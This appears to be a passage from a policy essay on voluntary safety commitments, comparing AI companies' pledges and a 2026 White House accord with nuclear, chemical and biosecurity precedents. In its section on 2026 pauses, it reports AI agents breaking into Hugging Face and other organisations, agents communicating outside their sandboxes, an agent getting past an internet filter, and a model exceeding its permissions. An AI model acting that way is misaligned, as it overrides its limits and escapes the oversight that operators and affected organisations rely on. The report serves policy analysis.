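*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

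One possible reason is that auditors mostly checked whether a company had the right management procedures, not how much it polluted. Companies also usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may lose the client if they are too strict. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this second problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

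### What AI companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release, reporting the models' limitations and protecting their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

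*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 yes-or-no tests based on these commitments to score what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest at 13 percent.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
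|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every category of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that also helped their business. As Wang and colleagues note, the market already rewards companies for describing what their models can do. Protecting model weights costs money and brings in no customers, and companies scored an average of 17 percent on it. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds, as the paper reports.

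A company with a low score may still have honored its promise. It may have kept its security measures private for good reason, and only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish anything. The wording was also so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the results.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the rest, but these large developers might have done much of the work anyway. Downs and colleagues found the same selection problem in treaties. The commitments remained in place after President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, but nobody was monitoring them, so keeping them required little of the companies.

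### Promises that depend on rivals

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several continents promised to publish safety frameworks setting thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later. By 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Each company set its own thresholds and decided whether it had crossed them.

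Some frameworks let a company lower its safeguards if a rival does. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic included a similar clause in its 2024 policy, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

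That reasoning holds for some dangers but not others. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, a second one may not help them much more. But suppose the danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, and each unsafe system independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. Adding a second unsafe system would then raise the total risk from 5 to 9.75 percent.

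A conditional promise can also deter rivals from lowering their safeguards, as retaliation does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This works only if a rival loses something when others lower theirs. A company that has already decided to cut corners may not care much if others do too, and may even welcome rules that let everyone do so.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's 2023 commitment to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

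Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

The change follows the logic of the race models, in which a company can be careful without falling behind only if it has a lead. That makes the new policy more believable than the old one but also weaker, because Anthropic no longer promises to pause in a close race, when a pause would be most valuable.

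### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public.

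On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety framework. It stopped any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

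Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest break-in was in April. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused some of its work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Within days, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. AP connected this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street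 Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do.

These events seem to show that companies pause because of incidents rather than promises. In February Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause, but it paused anyway in the summer, so the pledge can't have been the reason. OpenAI had a safety framework throughout, but the first of these pauses came after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's pause came months after its models' first break-in, so the trigger was people finding out rather than the break-in itself.

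But OpenAI's framework probably affected how the company responded. The "critical" threshold gave it a reason to restrict work on GPT-6 Astra rather than only repair the faults behind the July attack. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that internal safeguards can work, since the company's own tests found the problem before release. Even so, OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny by then and might have decided differently without it.

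The known cases also make incidents seem more important than they are, because a company that delays a model after a bad test result may never tell anyone. A two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended halt that Anthropic originally promised, so these pauses are weak evidence of what either company would do if safety required it to fall a year behind.

### The White House accord

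On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

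On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but no one can enforce it in court. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

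| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 | The AI accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could rivals profit from a member's caution? | Rarely, because most utilities had their own territory | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks compliance? | INPO staff and visitors from other utilities | Each company checks itself | An external auditor |
| What can a violator lose? | Standing among its peers, cheap insurance and possibly the plant's operation | Membership, in theory | Nothing specified in law |
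| Who stands behind the scheme? | A regulator that can close a plant | A regulator that polices emissions but not the codes | No federal regulator that licenses AI models |

AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's fear that one accident will hurt them all. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, people asked OpenAI's competitors hard questions too. But AI companies compete for the same customers and expect large rewards for getting ahead, so they can benefit when a rival pauses. A utility in the 1980s, by contrast, gained almost nothing when a plant in another state shut down.

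The accord's audits also look more like Responsible Care's certification, which made no measurable difference to that program, than like INPO's inspections. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised could come closer to INPO's model, since they would work inside the companies. Their influence will depend on who pays them, who sees their findings and what happens if a company ignores those findings. If insurers charged more or refused cover after a bad evaluation, companies would have some reason to act on the findings even without a new law.

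A law can also make companies' safety promises partly enforceable. California's SB 53, for instance, lets the state seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its published safety framework. This may encourage developers to promise less to avoid penalties.

Public attention will move on, as it did in the nuclear industry, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) kept sending inspectors. Nine years after Three Mile Island, the executives responsible for the Peach Bottom nuclear plant lost their jobs, although the plant had not had a serious accident. The accord gives nobody that kind of power over an AI company.

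## Measures that help even if rivals do not follow

Safety promises are hard to keep when breaking them brings an advantage. Some precautions avoid this problem because they benefit whoever adopts them regardless of what rivals do, which leaves the adopter no reason to defect.

Suppose two nuclear-armed states can each fit locks that prevent unauthorised launches. Each state's locks subtract 1 from its own payoff and add 2 to the payoff of both states, because a launch by a rogue officer could be disastrous for both. The table compares the locks with the agreed precaution in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

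| What one state does | Its payoff if the rival takes the same precaution | Its payoff if the rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps an agreed limit | 3 | 0 |
| Breaks the limit | 5 | 1 |
| Fits locks | 4 | 2 |
| Does without locks | 3 | 1 |

A state benefits from fitting locks whatever its rival does, so this measure works without inspections or threats. Mutual restraint depends on detection and retaliation, because a state gains by breaking the limit whether or not its rival keeps to it.

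The test excludes some worthwhile measures. If the locks cost 3, neither state would install them, although both would be better off if both did. The test also covers only competition, and a new government can still cancel a measure even when no rival has given it a reason to.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher, writes that the locks guard against enemies, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies, who were the original concern. In 1960, members of Congress visited NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands (The White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*).

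Many commanders disliked coded locks on nuclear weapons because they worried more that a weapon would fail when ordered to fire than that it would go off without authority. A lock that jammed once in 1,000 launches would have disabled, on average, only one of the 1,000 US Minuteman missiles. But if a Soviet strike had killed the people who held the codes, none of the missiles would have worked. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some short-range weapons still had no locks, and fitting them took another two years. Britain never put coded locks on its submarine missiles, partly because a crew might have to fire after an attack had destroyed the government in London.

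A safeguard can therefore benefit a country while making work harder for the people who operate it. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, said this led the Air Force to defeat one of its own locks. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recalled that Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, believed the locks on these missiles had been protecting the force. Blair told him that Strategic Air Command had set the codes to eight zeros, which every crew knew.

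The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied that until 1977 crews had to set a panel in the launch centre to eight zeros before turning their keys. The two statements may be compatible, because no crew has ever launched a Minuteman in war.

Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused permissive action links with other systems for controlling a weapon's use. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons in NATO commands, and The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a separate August 1963 paper on a link for Minuteman. Even if Blair was right about the zeros, the Air Force wasn't necessarily disobeying the 1962 order, though it would still have disabled a safeguard the defense secretary was relying on. Today, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red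 button*, the codes come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command, outside the missile crews' control.

### Paying a rival to disarm

One side can pay for a rival's precautions when they are worth more to it than to the rival. In late 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with nuclear weapons spread across several republics that could barely pay their soldiers. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying the weapons.

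By 2013, according to Lugar's office, the programme had helped to remove more than 7,600 strategic warheads from their missiles or aircraft, and to destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles, nearly 700 submarine missiles, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. Russia dismantled warheads itself and didn't let Americans watch.

These totals overstate what the money achieved, because the START I treaty already required many of the cuts. Critics in Congress complained that the aid freed Russian money for new weapons. But Russia was so short of money that it might have left old missiles and submarines to decay, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had even less to spend on removing theirs. The United States gained from each missile destroyed, however Russia spent its own money.

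The US Cooperative Threat Reduction programme still needed Russia's permission to work there. In October 2012 Russia announced that it wouldn't renew the main agreement, which expired the following June. Oil had made the country richer, and officials disliked American access to sensitive sites and terms that protected American contractors from legal claims. A narrower agreement continued some work on nuclear security. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended some nuclear cooperation, and that December Russia ended most of what remained. Political change stopped the programme, but the submarines it had already cut up could not be returned to service.

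The United States also bought the explosive material from Russian warheads. Under a 1993 agreement known as Megatons to Megawatts, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for 20,000 warheads at 25 kilograms each, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. For much of the programme, this fuel generated about a tenth of American electricity.

The deal survived price disputes, the Russian financial crisis of 1998 and several changes of president, and the last shipment arrived in December 2013. Russia was paid as it delivered, so neither side could gain much by cheating on any one shipment. Russia chose not to extend the deal because it expected better prices on the open market.

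The purchase also made it harder for American enrichment plants to compete, because the Russian fuel was cheap. By 2022 Russia was supplying about a quarter of the enriched uranium that American reactors used. Congress banned these imports in 2024 but allowed exceptions until the end of 2027.

### Hotlines and rules for warships

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct link, which began working that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, because writing gave leaders time to think and reduced mistakes in translation.

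In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the area, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't mistake them for an attack. Two days later, the Soviet premier used the hotline to make a threat, warning of possible military action if Israel didn't stop fighting.

A hotline works only if the other side answers, so it doesn't strictly count as a measure that helps without a partner. But a government gains little by cutting it, which makes the situation closer to a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, than to a prisoner's dilemma. One side may still stop answering to show displeasure. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

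The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more routine danger, collisions between American and Soviet warships, which often followed each other closely. In May 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks. Naval officers met privately every year to discuss complaints.

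Sean Lynn-Jones reported in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that dangerous incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1983. The two countries had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. Other changes at sea may explain part of the fall, but each captain had a reason to follow the agreement's rules, since a collision would damage his own ship. The agreement couldn't prevent deliberate confrontations. In 1988 Soviet vessels bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to protest at their route.

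### The American and Chinese AI channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a similar channel for AI incidents. They also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

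The governments left the practical details open. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, says each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other and would probably need technical staff. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments still hadn't said publicly who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert.

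On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

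According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this. The leaders announced no major breakthrough, and neither government said publicly that the incident channel had started working.

The channel would be harder to use than the rules for warships. Both ships' crews can see a near-collision, but a government may not know that an AI system built in its country has carried out an attack. OpenAI took a week or more to realise that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and an official channel couldn't have warned anyone sooner. An alert might also reveal what a country's best models can do. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects such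 information.

The AI channel also depends on politics. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but Trump has two years left in office. The Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted partly because naval officers ran it and met every year, and the AI channel doesn't yet have a similar arrangement.

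### Developing protection first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a principle for research funders and governments. They describe three kinds of technology worth advancing. Safety technologies make a risky technology safer, such as locks on warheads. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, limit the harm. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as the replacements for CFCs did.

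Risk depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose people will be able to make a new pathogen in 10 years, a vaccine against it will take 15, and the chance of an attack is 2 percent in each year between. The chance of an attack before the vaccine is ready is then about 10 percent. Getting the vaccine three years earlier would cut this to about 4 percent. Delaying the pathogen by three years would help just as much, but every capable laboratory would have to cooperate, whereas one country can speed up a vaccine alone.

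Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related proposal in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack, in areas including disease and computer security. He prefers this to letting a central authority decide who may use dangerous technology, because that authority could abuse its power or fall into the wrong hands.

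Defences against disease are the clearest examples. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and a volunteer received the first trial dose of Moderna's mRNA vaccine about nine weeks later. mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, so developers can adapt them to a new virus by changing the instructions. Testing and manufacturing took longer, and Britain authorised the first mRNA vaccine that December.

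Cleaning the air could help before anyone has identified the germ. Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light that kills airborne microbes but barely penetrates human skin. Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested them in a room-sized chamber where ventilation replaced the air three times an hour. The lamps had the effect of another 184 air changes an hour. If microbes enter a room at a steady rate, their concentration is inversely proportional to the number of air changes, so the lamps reduced it to 3/187, or 1.6 percent, of its original level. Researchers have much less evidence on how many infections the lamps prevent in ordinary buildings.

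Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found 30 days sooner is about a thousandth of the size. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in sewage, which may reveal a new disease before doctors recognise it, though the warning is useful only if somebody acts on it.

All three measures pass the no-partner test, because they protect a country from natural outbreaks even if nobody ever attacks it.

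### The cancelled vaccine projects

Passing that test didn't protect vaccine research from political change. On 5 August 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the government would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. He said the vaccines didn't protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Many scientists disagreed, citing evidence that the vaccines had prevented severe illness and millions of deaths.

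The United States stopped after a change of government and growing public hostility to these vaccines, not because a rival gave it a reason to, and the decision needed no vote in Congress. Kennedy's department had already cancelled a bird flu vaccine contract with Moderna, worth about $590 million, that the Biden administration had awarded in its last days. In December 2025 CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines, offered Moderna up to $54 million to continue testing that vaccine. The offer kept the vaccine in development but replaced less than a tenth of the cancelled contract.

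Some of the research survived, because scientists had published much of what they knew and companies could still sell existing mRNA vaccines. Protection is more vulnerable when one government pays for it and nobody uses it until a crisis. Indoor air cleaning might survive political change better, since thousands of schools, hospitals and offices can each buy the equipment and benefit from it every winter.

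### When protection backfires

Risk compensation, which can make safety research backfire in a race, may weaken other kinds of protection too. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had cancelled out the benefit of new American car safety rules by driving more dangerously. Later studies generally found a much smaller effect, and seat belts clearly save lives.

If a protective measure removes a share *r* of the harm from each risky act, and people take *a* times as many risks in response, the total harm is *a*(1 − *r*) times what it was. A measure that removes 20 percent of the harm from each act therefore increases total harm if risk-taking rises by more than a quarter, while one that removes 90 percent reduces total harm unless risk-taking increases at least tenfold. Stafford and colleagues found the same difference between small and large improvements in their race model.

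CSIS argues that risk compensation between nuclear rivals is weak when a rival doesn't notice the measure, or when its leaders care little about the people the measure protects. It is weakest inside a country's own forces, because a rogue officer who can't unlock a weapon has few other ways to start a war.

Missile defences are more dangerous than vaccines, because a state that can block retaliation may be more willing to attack first. CSIS notes that after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia, China and North Korea raced to deploy weapons that could defeat missile defences. If a rival responds by building more missiles, a defence that seemed useful without the rival's cooperation may leave its owner no safer. CSIS suggests defences that would work only against a small country such as North Korea and so would alarm Russia and China less. Vaccines rarely cause this problem, although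 a state that secretly immunised its troops might be preparing a biological attack. Sharing the vaccine would remove most of that suspicion.

Defensive research can also help attackers. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had tried to make a virus that would sterilise mice and had instead made one that killed even some vaccinated mice. Later that year someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who developed anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory, though scientists who reviewed the genetic evidence said it couldn't prove on its own where the spores came from. Work on air disinfection and sewage monitoring is safer in this respect because it doesn't require creating more dangerous pathogens.

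Some threats may have no adequate defence. In the 1980s the American arms control adviser Paul Nitze said that a missile defence had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defences had to cost less than adding the missiles to overcome them. No country has a defence that meets this standard against thousands of warheads. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right, future technologies could present the same problem. Even Buterin doubts that defensive technology alone would be enough against superintelligent AI. In 2025 he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency, which would require the international cooperation that defensive technology is supposed to make unnecessary.

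### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Some researchers argue that protection could help a country win the AI race. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee how failures will interact. Jackson expects AI to make such systems more complex and the resulting accidents to reduce AI's benefits, so he thinks countries should compete for the benefit that remains after these losses.

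Suppose one country adopts advanced AI three years before a more careful one. Each gains 100 a year once it adopts, but accidents reduce the leader's yearly gain to 60 and the careful country's to 80. The careful country's total gains catch up 12 years after the leader started.

This argument gives a government that cares mainly about winning a reason to prepare for accidents. The argument is weaker if the first country to build advanced AI can use its lead to shut others out, because the slower country may never get its 12 years. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, so they don't show how large the losses will be. And a country suffers only part of the harm from its AI accidents, so even a government that accepts his argument may spend too little on preventing accidents that mostly harm foreigners.

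Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also written for RAND, proposes resilience as an alternative to threatening sabotage. He wants the United States to protect its infrastructure, spread out its AI facilities and prepare to keep essential services running after an attack. He also wants it to keep up with rivals in AI, improve its intelligence about them and promise not to attack their projects. He expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough would give one country complete dominance. If one breakthrough does prove decisive, resilient infrastructure would do little to reassure the country that was behind.

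Most of Mazarr's plan doesn't depend on China's cooperation, but it conflicts with the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on. A country that hides and hardens its AI facilities protects itself from attack, but also makes it harder for others to stop a project that has become dangerous.
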